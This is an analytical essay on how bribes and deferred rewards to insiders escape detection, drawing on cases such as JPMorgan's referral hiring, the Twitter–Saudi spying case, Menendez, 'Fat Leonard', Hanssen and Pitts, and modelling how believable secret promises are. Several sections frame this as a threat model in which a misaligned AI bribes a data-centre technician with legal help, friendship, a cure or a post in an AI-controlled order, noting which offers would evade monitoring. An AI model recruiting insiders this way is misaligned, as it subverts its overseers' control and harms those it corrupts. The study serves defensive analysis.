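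At the American bank JPMorgan, the connection between hiring and business was in writing. Between 2006 and 2013, its bankers in Asia hired about 200 interns and employees whom clients had referred, under a scheme staff called the "Sons and Daughters Program". Officials at more than twenty Chinese state-owned companies had referred half of them, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. These officials could award banking business, and the SEC's *JPMorgan Chase Paying $264 Million to Settle FCPA Charges* (2016) puts the revenue from their referrals at more than $100 million.

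In late 2009, an official told a senior JPMorgan banker that hiring a particular candidate would strongly influence the bank's role in a state-owned company's share offering. Colleagues in New York judged the candidate unqualified for investment banking, but senior bankers created a new post for the candidate anyway, and JPMorgan got a leading role in the offering. Candidates hired through such referrals typically earned as much as other entry-level bankers, though many did tasks such as proofreading, according to the Justice Department's *JPMorgan’s Investment Bank In Hong Kong Agrees To Pay $72 Million Penalty*.

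JPMorgan had a review process meant to prevent it from hiring officials' relatives as a reward. Willkie's *JPMorgan Settles FCPA Enforcement Action Based on Hiring Relatives of Government Officials* (2016) explains that bankers instead used the process to select useful referrals. Employees used a compliance form with the answers already filled in, including that the bank had "no expected benefit" from the hire, and kept spreadsheets comparing referral hires with revenue.

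The bank did not report the scheme promptly, but later gave investigators its documents and made staff available for interview. It and its Hong Kong subsidiary paid about $264 million in penalties in 2016. The settlement is strong evidence of what the bankers intended, but weaker evidence about individual officials, some of whom may have asked for a favour without promising anything in return.

### Two Twitter employees and a Saudi official

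Ahmad Abouammo managed Twitter's relations with prominent users in the Middle East and North Africa. In December 2014 a Saudi official gave him a luxury watch, which he later tried to sell for at least $20,000. Within a week of receiving it, Abouammo began looking up private details of a well-known critic of the Saudi royal family, according to Wu's *Criminal Complaint*, the FBI's statement of the case.

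In February 2015 a close relative of Abouammo opened a bank account in Beirut, and ten days later the official sent $100,000 to it. Abouammo set up online access to the account for himself. By July he had moved about $60,000 to his American bank, including money for a deposit on a home. The official sent another $100,000 to the Beirut account that month and a third $100,000 to Abouammo's company in January 2016, after he had left Twitter. The relative's account was therefore used to pass money to Abouammo himself, and the FBI could trace the funds to him because he transferred them to the United States.

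Ali Alzabarah, a Twitter engineer, may have wanted help for his father as a reward. Between May and November 2015 he looked up the data of more than 6,000 users without permission. The complaint lists no payment to him. In a note he wrote that July, he complained that he had expected help with "Father's matter", at least "for what we did for them", and said that one phone call to the man in charge would solve it. He did not explain in the note what the matter was. The note suggests that he hoped for help, but it does not show that anyone had promised it.

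Alzabarah also wrote that he wanted a permanent position to secure his family's future. Twitter confronted him about his searches on 2 December 2015, and the next day he flew to Saudi Arabia with his wife and daughter. Within a month he had an email address at a charitable foundation that the official ran, where he worked on a team that monitored and manipulated social media. The job may have been a reward, a way to shelter him, or both. Twitter's records of the user accounts he had viewed were better evidence against him than any financial record.

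A jury convicted Abouammo in 2022 of fraud, money laundering, falsifying records and acting as an unregistered foreign agent. A federal appeals court upheld all the convictions in December 2024, in an opinion reprinted in the Supreme Court's *Abouammo v. US Joint Appendix* (2026). The court set aside his three-and-a-half-year sentence because the trial judge had used an outdated measure of the victims' losses, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Twitter Staffer Gets Sentence Thrown Out in Saudi Spying Case* (2024).

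Abouammo left prison in June 2025. A year later the Supreme Court unanimously overturned his conviction for falsifying records (Raymond, 2026, *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee’s obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case*). He had sent the FBI a fake invoice from his home in Seattle, but prosecutors had tried him in California. The ruling concerned only the place of trial and left his other convictions intact.

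### Which relatives the government asks about

American officials disclose information about their families on two main kinds of form. Ethics forms are used to identify conflicts of interest. They include the public Form 278e, which Admiral Burke had to file, and a confidential version for less senior staff. The SF-86, the questionnaire for security clearances, is used mostly to identify foreign ties and personal vulnerabilities. Most people with clearances file only the SF-86.

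| Person | Ethics forms | SF-86 |
|---|---|---|
| Spouse | Assets, debts, employer and some gifts | Identity, foreign contacts and foreign financial interests |
| Dependent child | Assets, debts and some gifts | Identity, foreign financial interests and benefits from foreign countries |
| Unmarried partner in the same home | Nothing | Identity, some foreign contacts and foreign financial interests |
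| Parent or independent adult child | Nothing | Identity and citizenship, but not general finances |
| Friend | Nothing | Close or continuing foreign contacts, and a few people who can vouch for the applicant |

The SF-86 requires applicants to list many relatives but to give financial information about only a few. Investigators check government records on the spouse or partner of someone seeking a top secret clearance. Under a 1995 executive order, people with access to some especially sensitive secrets must report the finances of their spouse and dependent children. The automated checks in continuous vetting cover only the enrolled worker.

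A federal employee can break ethics rules by accepting a reward that no form specifically asks about. The rules treat a gift to an employee's parent, sibling or child, including an adult child, as a gift to the employee if the giver chose the recipient because of that relationship and the employee knew about the gift and went along with it.

Claiborne answered "No" when asked on the SF-86 whether she had close or continuing contact with foreign nationals to whom she, a spouse or a cohabitant had ties of affection, influence or obligation. The question covered her contact with the two agents, and an honest answer would have named them.

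### Whether to monitor more relatives

The security argument for covering more relatives and friends is that people care about more than their spouses and young children. The largest benefits in Claiborne's case went to an adult other than her spouse, and Druyun's daughter was also an adult. Relatives can also be used to explain away illicit money. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, said his sudden wealth came from his wife's family in Colombia. Investigators with better information about his in-laws might have rejected that explanation sooner.

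The privacy argument starts from consent. Workers agree to searches of their own records in return for a job, but a brother or adult daughter has not agreed and may not be on speaking terms with the worker. Workers often do not know what their parents or siblings earn, so requiring them to report it would punish some of them for ignorance.

A collection of relatives' records would also be a target. In 2015 OPM announced that hackers had stolen background investigation records on 21.5 million people. About 1.8 million of them had never applied for a clearance, and most of these were applicants' spouses or partners. A larger file on relatives would be even more useful to a foreign intelligence service looking for someone with a sick parent or an unemployed son.

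The number of relatives is also a problem. Enrolling five relatives for each of the 4.18 million people in continuous vetting would add almost 21 million people, less any overlap. If one in a hundred produced an alert each year, investigators would have to resolve about 200,000 more alerts on top of their existing backlog. Nearly all of these would concern ordinary debts, arrests and house purchases.

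Automated checks on relatives would also have done little in the four cases. American databases would not have recorded the fees that Chinese agents paid to a school in Shanghai. Boeing's employment of Druyun's relatives was already known. JPMorgan was rewarding officials in China, and the Twitter employees were private-sector workers outside the clearance system.

A narrower duty looks more promising. Workers would report any benefit they know anyone has received because of the worker's job. This would spare relatives from routine searches. It depends on honest answers, but a lie can itself be a crime, often one that is easier to prove than the bargain behind it. Claiborne, for example, pleaded guilty to a conspiracy that involved lying to investigators, not to espionage.

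### A job won on merit

The JPMorgan case is fairly easy to judge because the candidates were unqualified. Suppose instead that the technician's daughter is a capable engineer who gets a real job at a firm that also wants access to the data centre. To call the job an inducement, an investigator would have to show that the firm gave or used it to obtain access, and that the technician understood this.

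Her ability does not settle the first point. If twenty equally good engineers apply for one post, a fair draw gives her a 5% chance. A firm that picks her because of her parent's access raises that to 100%, so most of the job's value to her comes from the favour, even though she deserves the post as much as the other applicants. The firm's purpose could show in messages that mention the data centre, a post that did not exist before she applied, or managers who skipped the usual interviews. JPMorgan's records contained this kind of evidence, and most of it would have been just as damning if the candidates had been excellent.

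If the daughter was the best applicant and would have got the job anyway, the firm has given nothing extra. It could still turn the job into an inducement later by telling the technician that she will keep it only if the firm gets into the building. The threat works if the technician believes it, even if the firm is bluffing.

The technician's understanding is usually harder to prove. Most parents are pleased when a child finds work, so gratitude alone is not enough, though Druyun's confession shows that it can affect decisions worth billions. An investigator would look for a conversation linking the job to the access, or a change in the technician's conduct, such as letting the firm's staff in without the usual checks. If the technician told the data centre about the daughter's job and stayed out of all dealings with the firm, there would be little reason to suspect a bargain, even if the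 firm had hoped for one.

How much proof an investigator needs depends on what they want to do with it. A criminal court needs proof beyond reasonable doubt. Officials who decide on clearances follow guidelines that resolve doubts in favour of national security, so they can withdraw access on much weaker evidence. A private data centre can act on even less, since it can move the technician to work unrelated to the firm without deciding whether anyone has done anything wrong.

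## Forgiven debts, help in kind and promised status

Some rewards bring no new income to the recruit or to anyone close to them. A creditor can forgive a debt, a contractor can pay for the recruit's weekend hotel room, and a foreign government can offer a passport or a rank.

### What a credit report shows when a debt disappears

A credit report does not show who paid a debt. If a stranger pays off a worker's $30,000 card balance, the next report shows a zero balance, just as it would if the worker had paid it from savings. If Iraq had quietly paid off Brian Regan's credit cards, his credit report would have improved.

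American law doesn't require lenders to report to the credit bureaus, and private individuals seldom can, so when an acquaintance forgives a loan, the borrower's credit report usually doesn't change. A bank that writes off part of a debt leaves a much fuller record.

| What happens to a $30,000 debt | Credit report | Other records |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else pays off a card | The balance falls to zero | The card company's record of the payment; the payer's bank account |
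| Someone else pays overdue mortgage instalments | The loan changes from late to current, though the old late payments stay in the history | The mortgage company's record of the payment; the payer's bank account |
| A bank accepts $10,000 and writes off the rest | A note that the borrower settled for less than the full amount, usually for up to seven years | A form telling the tax authorities about the cancelled $20,000 |
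| An acquaintance forgives a private loan | Usually nothing | The original transfer, if it went through a bank; any written agreement or messages |

The federal guidelines for clearance decisions treat unpaid debts as a warning sign, partly because people who are short of money may be easier to bribe. They count a good-faith effort to repay in the worker's favour. They also list unexplained wealth as a concern, so an adjudicator could ask where the money for a sudden repayment came from, but only if someone noticed the repayment. DCSA does not publish the rules that trigger its alerts, and one of them may cover sudden repayments. Most sudden repayments have ordinary explanations, such as an inheritance or a refinanced house.

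People with top secret clearances must report any "unusual infusion of assets" of $10,000 or more. A lottery win clearly counts, but whether a forgiven loan does is less clear, since the borrower receives no new asset.

Debt also gives the promiser leverage that cash does not, because a lender who offers to forgive a loan after the act can still demand repayment if the recruit backs out.

### The Menendez mortgage payment

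In 2019 Robert Menendez of New Jersey was the senior Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. His girlfriend, Nadine Arslanian, whom he married the next year, had fallen behind on her mortgage and faced foreclosure. That July a company owned by Wael Hana, a New Jersey businessman, paid about $23,000 to bring the loan up to date. Egypt had recently given the company a monopoly on certifying imports of American meat as halal, and Menendez had pressed a senior official at the US Department of Agriculture to stop objecting to the monopoly.

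Another businessman, Jose Uribe, wanted Menendez to interfere with insurance fraud investigations in New Jersey. He gave Arslanian $15,000 in cash towards a Mercedes convertible and then made the monthly payments until 2022.

Members of Congress do not go through the clearance process, so nobody was vetting Bob Menendez. Checks on his credit would have missed both debts anyway, because they were Nadine Menendez's. Her credit report would have shown a troubled mortgage becoming current and a car loan in good standing. The lenders' files and the businessmen's accounts showed who made the payments.

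After the FBI searched their home in June 2022, Menendez and his wife repaid Hana and Uribe with cheques that described the money as loans. A real loan and a gift can look identical in a bank record until repayment falls due, so a jury has to rely on what the parties wrote and did. Prosecutors called the loan story a cover-up, and in July 2024 a jury convicted Menendez of bribery, obstruction of justice and other crimes. A judge sentenced him to 11 years in prison the following January.

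The debts were a small part of the evidence. The agents had found gold bars and more than $480,000 in cash, and Uribe pleaded guilty and testified. Prosecutors would have had a much harder case with only the $23,000 mortgage payment.

### "Fat Leonard" and the Seventh Fleet

Leonard Francis, a Malaysian businessman known as "Fat Leonard", ran Glenn Defense Marine Asia, which supplied US Navy ships in Asian ports with fuel, tugboats, food and sewage removal. He gave officers of the Seventh Fleet, which operates in the western Pacific, more in kind than in cash. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Leonard Glenn Francis Sentenced to 15 Years in Prison* puts the cash at over $500,000. It lists "hundreds of thousands of dollars" for each of four other categories: prostitutes, travel and hotels, meals and entertainment, and luxury gifts, including watches, handbags and Spanish suckling pigs.

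In return, Navy personnel promoted the company in procurement and gave Francis classified ship schedules and details of competitors' bids. He steered ships to ports where he could overcharge, and admitted to cheating the Navy of tens of millions of dollars. The bribes were much smaller, seldom more than five figures per officer, according to The Maritime Executive's *Judge Throws Out Five "Fat Leonard" Convictions Over Procedural Failures*.

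When a contractor pays for an officer's weekend in a hotel suite, the officer receives no money to deposit and has no lasting possession afterward. The bill appears in the hotel's and the contractor's records. Some of the gifts lasted longer, and an investigator who visited an officer's home might have wondered about a watch. But continuous vetting does not include home visits, and it did not yet exist at the time.

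The scheme went on for a very long time. Downey (2026), in *‘Fat Leonard’ Corrupted The Navy. Will Trump Pardon Him?*, dates the alleged bribery from 1992 to 2012. One reason it lasted is that Francis was good at his job. After suicide bombers attacked the destroyer USS Cole in Yemen in 2000, the Navy demanded much tighter security in port, and in some places only his company could provide it. Mark Montgomery, who commanded a destroyer squadron in the region from 2007 to 2009, told USNI News' *Paying the Price* (2019) that the company had handled about three-quarters of his ships' hundred or so port visits. (The Navy later censured Montgomery over his dealings with Francis. He denies any wrongdoing.)

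Hospitality also made the bribes harder to notice, because a bribed officer would not have stood out among the other guests. Hundreds of Navy personnel did business with Francis or attended his events, and many of them did nothing corrupt. Some paid for their dinners, though less than the dinners cost.

Navy personnel also passed Francis information about the investigations. One of them, John Beliveau, an agent of the Naval Criminal Investigative Service, shared the service's files on the company and later received a 12-year sentence. Investigators eventually planted a false report that they had closed the case. Francis flew to San Diego in September 2013, where they arrested him.

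His own records became the best evidence against the officers. He pleaded guilty in 2015, met investigators dozens of times and handed over receipts, photographs and financial records. By January 2019 prosecutors had obtained 33 indictments and 22 guilty pleas. They had also sent the Navy the names of almost 450 people they had decided not to prosecute. According to USNI News, as of early 2018 the Navy had taken administrative action against about 40 of these people and court-martialled a handful, and about 170 were still awaiting a decision.

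The number of people examined is a poor guide to the number bribed. *U.S. Navy's "Fat Leonard" Scandal Expands* (2017), in The Maritime Executive, gave an earlier count of 440 people under investigation, including 60 admirals, but the Navy had already cleared 230 of the 440. Ray Mabus, who was Navy secretary until 2017, said that anyone who had held a senior post in the Pacific at the time came under suspicion. Some waited years to be cleared and retired instead of being promoted.

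Judge Janis Sammartino later found that prosecutors had withheld evidence from the defence. In September 2023 she threw out the felony convictions of four former officers and let them plead guilty to a misdemeanour with a $100 fine, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge admonishes prosecutors in ‘Fat Leonard’ case, clears four Navy officers*. In May 2024 she did the same for four more men and dismissed the whole case against a fifth, Stephen Shedd, who had testified for the prosecution.

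Those five had together admitted taking almost $400,000 in bribes. KPBS's *More felony convictions overturned as 'Fat Leonard' case unravels* (2024) quotes the judge: "Nothing is saying these men are not guilty." At least nine felony convictions were overturned because of how the government handled the evidence, so the reversals are little evidence of whether the men took the gifts.

Francis fled to Venezuela in 2022, shortly before his sentencing, and returned to American custody in December 2023. Sammartino sentenced him to 15 years in November 2024, and a federal appeals court upheld the sentence a year later (Bloomberg Law, *‘Fat Leonard’ Jail Sentence for Navy Bribes Upheld on Appeal*, 2025). Francis has since told a Washington Post reporter that he will ask President Trump for a pardon.

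### Citizenship, rank and a place in a new order

The officers at least consumed something that had a price. Status often has none, and some recruits want it more than money.

Nathan Laatsch was an IT specialist in the Defense Intelligence Agency's Insider Threat Division, which monitors the agency's systems for staff who betray it. In March 2025 he emailed a friendly foreign government to offer classified information, saying he objected to the Trump administration's values. News reports identify the country as Germany, according to JNS's *Former US defense intelligence staffer pleads guilty*. The foreign government alerted the United States, ClearanceJobs reports, and an FBI agent replied to Laatsch in its place.

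Laatsch left a first batch of documents in a Virginia park on 1 May. On 7 May he indicated that he wanted something in return for continuing, and the next day he specified "citizenship for your country". He did not expect things in the United States to improve, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Government Employee Arrested for Attempting to Provide Classified Information*. He was "not opposed to other compensation" but said he did not need "material compensation". The FBI arrested him on 29 May after he handed over a second batch.

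He pleaded guilty on 26 August 2026 and could receive a life sentence. Under the plea agreement, he will recommend at least 11 years and prosecutors will recommend no more than 18. The judge is due to sentence him on 27 January 2027. No foreign government received the documents, because the FBI controlled both handovers (Belmore, 2026, *Alexandria man pleads guilty in DIA classified documents case*).

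Laatsch asked for nothing when he delivered the first batch, so his politics explain it. He then asked for citizenship in return for continuing. Citizenship was worth more to him than a title because it would have given him somewhere else to live. A search of his bank and credit records would have found no payment and apparently no financial need. Clearance holders must report an application for foreign citizenship, but that rule depends on their honesty. The case is good evidence that a recruit may want status, but not that a state would have granted it, because the only person negotiating with him worked for the FBI.

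British and American intelligence rewarded Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, with rank. He spied for both countries from April 1961 until his arrest in October 1962. His career had stalled after the KGB learned that his father had fought against the Bolsheviks in the Russian civil war. *The Spy Who Saved the World* (1992), a history by Jerrold Schecter and Peter Deriabin based on CIA files, portrays him as hungry for recognition. When he visited London in 1961, his handlers photographed him in the uniforms of a British and an American colonel, and the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service came to meet him. He also wanted to meet the Queen, as the cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin had just done, but did not get to.

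The uniforms cost Penkovsky's handlers almost nothing, and he could not take them home, so Soviet investigators would have found no sign of his new rank in his finances. He drew the KGB's attention through his contact with Janet Chisholm, the wife of a British intelligence officer in Moscow, whom its surveillance teams were following. A Soviet court sentenced him to death in May 1963. His handlers had also promised him a job in the West, and he had strong grievances of his own, so nobody can say how much the rank motivated him.

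A larger reward is a high position in a new political order. Vidkun Quisling, the leader of a small Norwegian fascist party, hoped to rule the country. He met Hitler in December 1939 and gave a German officer information about Norway's defences a few days before Germany invaded in April 1940. On the day of the invasion he declared himself prime minister, but the Germans pushed him aside within a week. They made him head of a puppet government in 1942, and Norway executed him in 1945.

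Quisling could get the position he hoped for only if Germany won, which gave him a reason to help it win beyond anything he had agreed to do. A recruit who expects a ministry has a stake in what happens next that a recruit paid in cash may not have. If the new regime takes power, its police are unlikely to investigate how he became a minister. An AI that planned to take power could offer a similar position, although it might not deliver.

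### Work that an AI could do for a recruit

Francis had to buy the hotel rooms. A foreign service that wants to help a recruit with a lawsuit has to hire a lawyer, who must be paid and might reveal the arrangement. An AI could do much of the work itself, without paying a supplier or involving another witness.

The table separates what AI models already do for ordinary users in 2026 from promises that go beyond it.

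| Kind of help | What models do in 2026 | What remains conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | Draft letters, contracts and court filings; explain the law, sometimes with serious mistakes | Reliably winning a particular case |
| Software | Write, test and repair working programs | Secretly building and running a business that makes the recruit rich |
| Tutoring | Explain a subject, set exercises and mark them | Guaranteeing a child a place at a chosen university |
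| Medical research | Summarise studies, suggest possible diagnoses and help to design drugs | Curing a named patient of an incurable disease |
| Belonging | Hold conversations that some people experience as friendship | Giving the recruit high standing in a society that an AI controls |

Friendship belongs alongside professional services here because some users already value it highly. When OpenAI replaced its model GPT-4o in August 2025, users protested, some saying they had lost a friend, and the company restored the model for paying customers within days. Such an attachment is not in itself an inducement, but it could become one if a model made its warmth conditional on a favour.

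Help in kind can cost an AI very little. If a model's developer charges $10 per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), a legal letter that takes 3,000 tokens costs three cents, while a lawyer might charge several hundred dollars. If a misaligned AI were running on its developer's computers, the developer would pay the three cents.

However, the letter is also cheap for the recruit, who can get a similar one from a public chatbot for the price of a monthly subscription, or for free. As with the daughter who would have got the job anyway, the promiser has given little that the recruit couldn't have had otherwise, and few people would risk prison for everyday legal, coding or teaching help.

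To offer more, a misaligned AI would have to provide something that public models do not, such as a stronger model than any on sale, help with tasks that other models refuse, or an enormous amount of work. A hundred copies of a model, each producing 50 tokens a second for 30 days, would generate about 13 billion tokens, which would cost about $130,000 at the same price. A developer that tracked its computing by user could see consumption on that scale, but a three-cent letter would not stand out among millions of others. The help that is hardest to tell from ordinary use is therefore also the least worth betraying an employer for.

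An AI model's help could still be worth a great deal to a technician who is frightened of losing a custody case. The technician may never have thought of asking a chatbot for help, or may not trust one until it has spent weeks on the case. Both the help and the contact with the AI model that promised it would look like normal use. Penkovsky's meetings with Chisholm gave him away, but many employers encourage their staff to talk to an AI model every day. The conversation may remain in the developer's logs, though, and a deal spelled out there would be clearer evidence than most bribery investigators ever get.

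A promised cure would be the most powerful offer in the table, and the furthest from what models can do now. A parent might do things to save a dying child that they would not do for any salary. AI has already contributed to drug development. Insilico Medicine used it to find the biological target and design the molecule for rentosertib, a treatment for a fatal scarring of the lungs. In a trial of 71 patients, published in 2025, those on the highest dose gained some lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost a little. This early result is encouraging, but the trial was small, and the drug is far from a cure that anyone could promise to a particular patient.

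Even a correct design would not treat the child by itself. In early 2025, doctors in Philadelphia gave a baby, KJ Muldoon, a gene-editing therapy made for him alone to correct a rare liver disorder. It took about six months, the combined work of hospital doctors, university scientists and manufacturers, and permission from the Food and Drug Administration. Unless it had its own robots and laboratories, an AI that designed such a therapy in an afternoon would still need people to make, test and inject it. Their work would produce orders, invoices and medical records, and many people would wonder where the design had come from.

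## Why a secret promise is hard to believe

A recruit who is promised a deferred reward has to act before receiving anything and trust that the reward will come. This is true of a parent who opens a guarded door today in return for a child's cure next year, and of a data centre technician who expects a fortune in five years. Deferral keeps the reward out of the recruit's financial records, but it also lets the promiser break the promise after getting what it wants.

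### A game in two steps

In the simplest model, the recruit first decides whether to act, and the promiser then decides whether to pay. Suppose the access is worth $3 million to the promiser, the promised reward is $1 million, and the recruit, a technician, would risk prison for $200,000 in hand.

| What happens | Technician's net gain | Promiser's net gain |
|---|---|---|
| The technician refuses | $0 | $0 |
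| The technician acts and the promiser pays | $800,000 | $2 million |
| The technician acts and the promiser does not pay | −$200,000 | $3 million |

Once the technician has acted, a promiser who cares only about money is $1 million better off by not paying. A technician who foresees this refuses the deal, even though both sides would gain if the promise were kept.

Making a promise costs nothing, so someone who doesn't intend to pay can make the same offer as someone who does. A bigger offer is not necessarily more convincing, because the promiser would save more by not paying.

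Some promisers are less calculating, and a recruit doesn't need certainty. The recruit's decision depends on the promise's credibility, meaning how likely the recruit thinks the promiser is to pay. If the technician values a dollar next year at 90 cents today, then a certain $1 million in five years is worth about $590,000 now. At a credibility of 20% it is worth about $118,000, which is less than the technician wants for the risk. At 50% it is worth about $295,000, and the technician accepts. The break-even point is about 34%.

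Everyday bribery fits this reasoning. In 2009 Transparency International, an anti-corruption group, surveyed households in 66 countries. Of those that felt certain a bribe would get them the service they wanted, 28% had paid one in the past year, compared with 13% of those that were uncertain. Some of the first group may have been certain because they had already bribed someone successfully, so the gap does not show how much certainty encourages bribery.

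### How large a promise can enforce itself

The promiser's calculation changes if it wants more from the recruit later. Suppose a reward R is due today, and the recruit will stop cooperating for good if it does not arrive. Let v be the promiser's yearly net gain from continued cooperation, and let δ (delta) be its yearly discount factor, the value today of a dollar that arrives in a year. By not paying, the promiser saves R once but loses v next year, v the year after, and so on. The value today of everything it loses is

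δv + δ²v + δ³v + … = δv/(1 − δ).

A self-enforcing promise is one that the promiser gains by keeping, without any court or outside enforcer. A promise meets that test if the reward is no larger than the loss:

R ≤ δv/(1 − δ).

With v at $50,000 and δ at 0.9, the limit is $45,000 divided by 0.1, or $450,000. It is very sensitive to the assumptions.

| Situation when the reward falls due | v | δ | Largest self-enforcing promise |
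|---|---|---|---|
| The recruit will stay useful indefinitely | $50,000 | 0.9 | $450,000 |
| The same, with a less patient promiser | $50,000 | 0.8 | $200,000 |
| Each year there is a one-in-ten chance that the arrangement ends | $50,000 | 0.81 (0.9 × 0.9) | About $213,000 |
| The recruit is about to lose access | $0 | 0.9 | $0 |

The formula does not include how useful the recruit is on the day of the promise. What matters to the technician is what the promiser will still want from them in five years, which may be nothing after a resignation or a transfer. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to escape monitoring by deferring payment, because the promiser has least to lose by keeping the money once the recruit has left the job. A promised job is a partial exception, since a company such as Next Jump could expect some useful work from Admiral Burke for his salary.

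A known end date can undermine a secret promise well before the date arrives. If both sides know that the recruit will retire in three years, the promiser has no reason to pay for the last act, so the recruit has no reason to perform it. The promiser then has no future cooperation to protect by paying for the second-last act, and the same logic applies to every earlier one. People seldom think that far ahead, but a recruit close to retirement has good reason to demand cash in advance.

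The formula also assumes that an unpaid recruit can walk away. A promiser with proof of the recruit's first betrayal may be able to force a second by threatening to reveal the first, in which case the promiser loses nothing by not paying.

### No court for a cheated spy

Courts usually make the promises in ordinary contracts believable by making them expensive to break. They do not do this for promises to spies, even when a lawful government had every right to make the promise.

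In July 1861 President Lincoln hired William Lloyd to go behind Confederate lines and report on troops and forts for $200 a month. Lloyd stayed for the whole war and sent back information, but the government paid only his expenses, leaving roughly $9,000 owed at the agreed rate. The administrator of his estate sued, and in 1876 the Supreme Court rejected the claim. In *Totten, Administrator, v. United States*, Justice Stephen Field had no doubt that Lincoln could make such a contract or that the government could lawfully pay, but he objected to the lawsuit. He reasoned that both sides had agreed to permanent silence, so going to court would break the contract: "The secrecy which such contracts impose precludes any action for their enforcement." A spy therefore had to rely on whatever the officials in charge of the secret fund chose to pay.

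In *Tenet v. Doe* (2005), Chief Justice William Rehnquist reaffirmed that rule for a unanimous court. A couple had sued, saying they had spied for the CIA during the Cold War. The husband was a senior diplomat of a hostile country, and the two had wanted to defect. They said CIA officers persuaded them to stay and spy first, promising to "ensure financial and personal security for life". The government neither confirmed nor denied any of this.

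By their account, the CIA later brought them to the United States under new names, helped them become citizens and paid them a stipend. JURIST's *Supreme Court says secrecy requirement stops former spies suing CIA for support* (2005) puts the stipend at $27,000 a year. The payments ended after the husband found a job. In 1997 he lost it and asked for help. The CIA allegedly replied that it had no funds, and later that the benefits they had received were adequate for their services. They lost two internal appeals.

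The couple argued that they were suing over the CIA's failure to treat them fairly, not over a contract. Rehnquist held that how they described the claim made no difference if it depended on a secret spying relationship. He worried that even a small chance of exposure in court might frighten other sources into silence. The rule protects spies' secrecy but prevents them from enforcing a bargain in court.

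If the couple's account is right, the CIA kept much of its promise even though no court could force it to. An agency that wants to recruit more diplomats as spies has a reason to look after those it recruited earlier. The part the CIA refused came due about a decade after the couple had left their posts, when they had nothing more to offer it.

A recruit who betrays the United States for a foreign state can't enforce the promise of a reward in an American court, because American courts don't enforce agreements to commit crimes. The recruit also couldn't complain in public without confessing.

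### Robert Hanssen and the money in Moscow

Robert Hanssen knew how intelligence services treat their sources, because he worked in counterintelligence at the FBI. FBI agent Stefan Pluta's *Affidavit in Support of Criminal Complaint, Arrest Warrant and Search Warrants* (2001) quotes Hanssen's correspondence with Moscow at length.

In October 1985 Hanssen wrote anonymously to a KGB officer in Washington, offering secret documents and suggesting that the KGB pay him $100,000. The KGB left him $50,000 in a park a month later. He replied that he had little use for more than $100,000, since he could not easily spend or invest the excess without raising suspicion. He asked instead for diamonds and, eventually, an escape plan.

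Money held in Moscow avoided that difficulty, and it cost the KGB nothing until he collected it. According to Pluta, the KGB put $100,000 into an escrow account for him at a Soviet bank in September 1987, then $50,000 in August 1988 and another $50,000 in August 1989. In November 1987 the KGB told him about the first deposit, which it said would earn 6–7% interest.

Contact lapsed after December 1991, the month the Soviet Union dissolved. When it resumed, Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, wrote to Hanssen on or before 6 October 1999 that the sum set aside for him had risen to about $800,000. The SVR left him $50,000 in cash with the letter.

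The figure is hard to reconcile with the recorded deposits. At 6–7% a year, compounded, those three sums would have grown to between about $390,000 and $430,000 by late 1999. Either Moscow had added money that Pluta does not list, or someone chose a number that sounded encouraging, and Hanssen had no way to check.

He didn't believe it. In a letter written on or before 8 June 2000, he said that both sides knew nobody had set the money aside for him "except in some vague accounting sense". He told the Russians never to patronise him at that level, then forgave them. In another letter, written on or before 17 November, he called the account at best an accounting entry that might become real at some uncertain date. "We do the same", he added, apparently meaning American intelligence.

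But he went on spying. Moscow did give him more than $600,000 in cash and diamonds over the years, and contact also seems to have mattered to him. In March 2000, after months without a reply, he complained of "a long and lonely time" and asked the Russians at least to say goodbye. The promised $800,000 was probably not what kept him going, but it may have had some effect, since even in the November letter he asked, half joking, how he would get the money when he retired.

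Moscow never had to show whether it would pay Hanssen, because the FBI arrested him on 18 February 2001, before his planned retirement that April, and he died in prison in 2023. Six days before the arrest, the FBI had found a package with another $50,000 that the Russians had left for him. Arguing against bail in *Government Proffer in Support of Detention*, the prosecutors Fahey, Bellows, Williams and colleagues (2001) cited the $800,000 "waiting for him in Moscow", which Hanssen had dismissed as a bookkeeping entry, as a reason to expect him to flee.

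### Earl Pitts asks for his reserve

Earl Pitts, another FBI counterintelligence agent, took a similar promise more seriously. He approached the KGB in New York in July 1987 and sold it secrets until 1992. In *Affidavit in Support of Criminal Complaint, Arrest Warrant, and Search Warrants*, his colleague David Lambert counted $124,224.66 in deposits and credit card payments over those years that the known income of Pitts and his wife could not explain. Pitts also believed that Moscow was holding more than $100,000 in reserve for him.

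In August 1995 the FBI sent Pitts an undercover officer posing as a Russian intelligence officer. Pitts accepted $15,000 and began spying, believing he was working for the Russians again. That December another undercover officer asked if he knew about his reserve account. "I've been told about it," Pitts said, but he could not remember the amount. The next summer he suggested that the Russians might pay him from the reserve account because his recent information was not as good as before. On 13 December 1996 he asked to draw on the account in January and February. The FBI arrested him five days later.

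No American bank statement could have shown the money held in reserve for Pitts, but he revealed it by trying to collect it. He had no account number and could not independently verify that the people offering to check the balance were Russian.

Nothing in Lambert's account suggests that Moscow tried to pay Pitts after 1992, when he had moved to work that interested Moscow less. The formula would predict this, but caution could also explain it, and Pitts himself accepted that the two sides had needed to break contact.

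### What makes a secret promise believable

*Corrupt Relational Contracting* (2002), by the economists Lambsdorff and Teksoz, starts from the fact that corrupt partners must hide their deals and cannot go to court. Such deals are therefore harder to arrange than legal ones and tend to depend on an existing relationship. The partners may do legal business together for years, belong to the same firm or political party, or move in the same social circle. A partner who cheats then loses the legal relationship too. In the formula, this adds the profits from honest trade to v.

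Repeated dealing is the most common support for a promise, and Hanssen's case has two small examples. In May 1989 the KGB left him no payment but promised one next time, and in August he received $30,000. He had also returned two diamonds for cash, and the KGB promised to compensate him, which it did in December as part of a $38,000 payment. The KGB paid both deferred rewards within months, while he was still handing over hundreds of pages of secrets. Most of his cash payments were between $10,000 and $40,000, so neither side had much to gain by cheating on any one exchange.

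Paying part of the reward in advance makes the promise easier to believe because less remains to be paid. If a promise is self-enforcing only up to $450,000, a promised reward of $600,000 becomes self-enforcing once the promiser has paid $150,000. The advance also shows that the promiser has money. However, a promiser who plans to cheat may still find it worthwhile to pay a little first, so the advance does not prove good faith.

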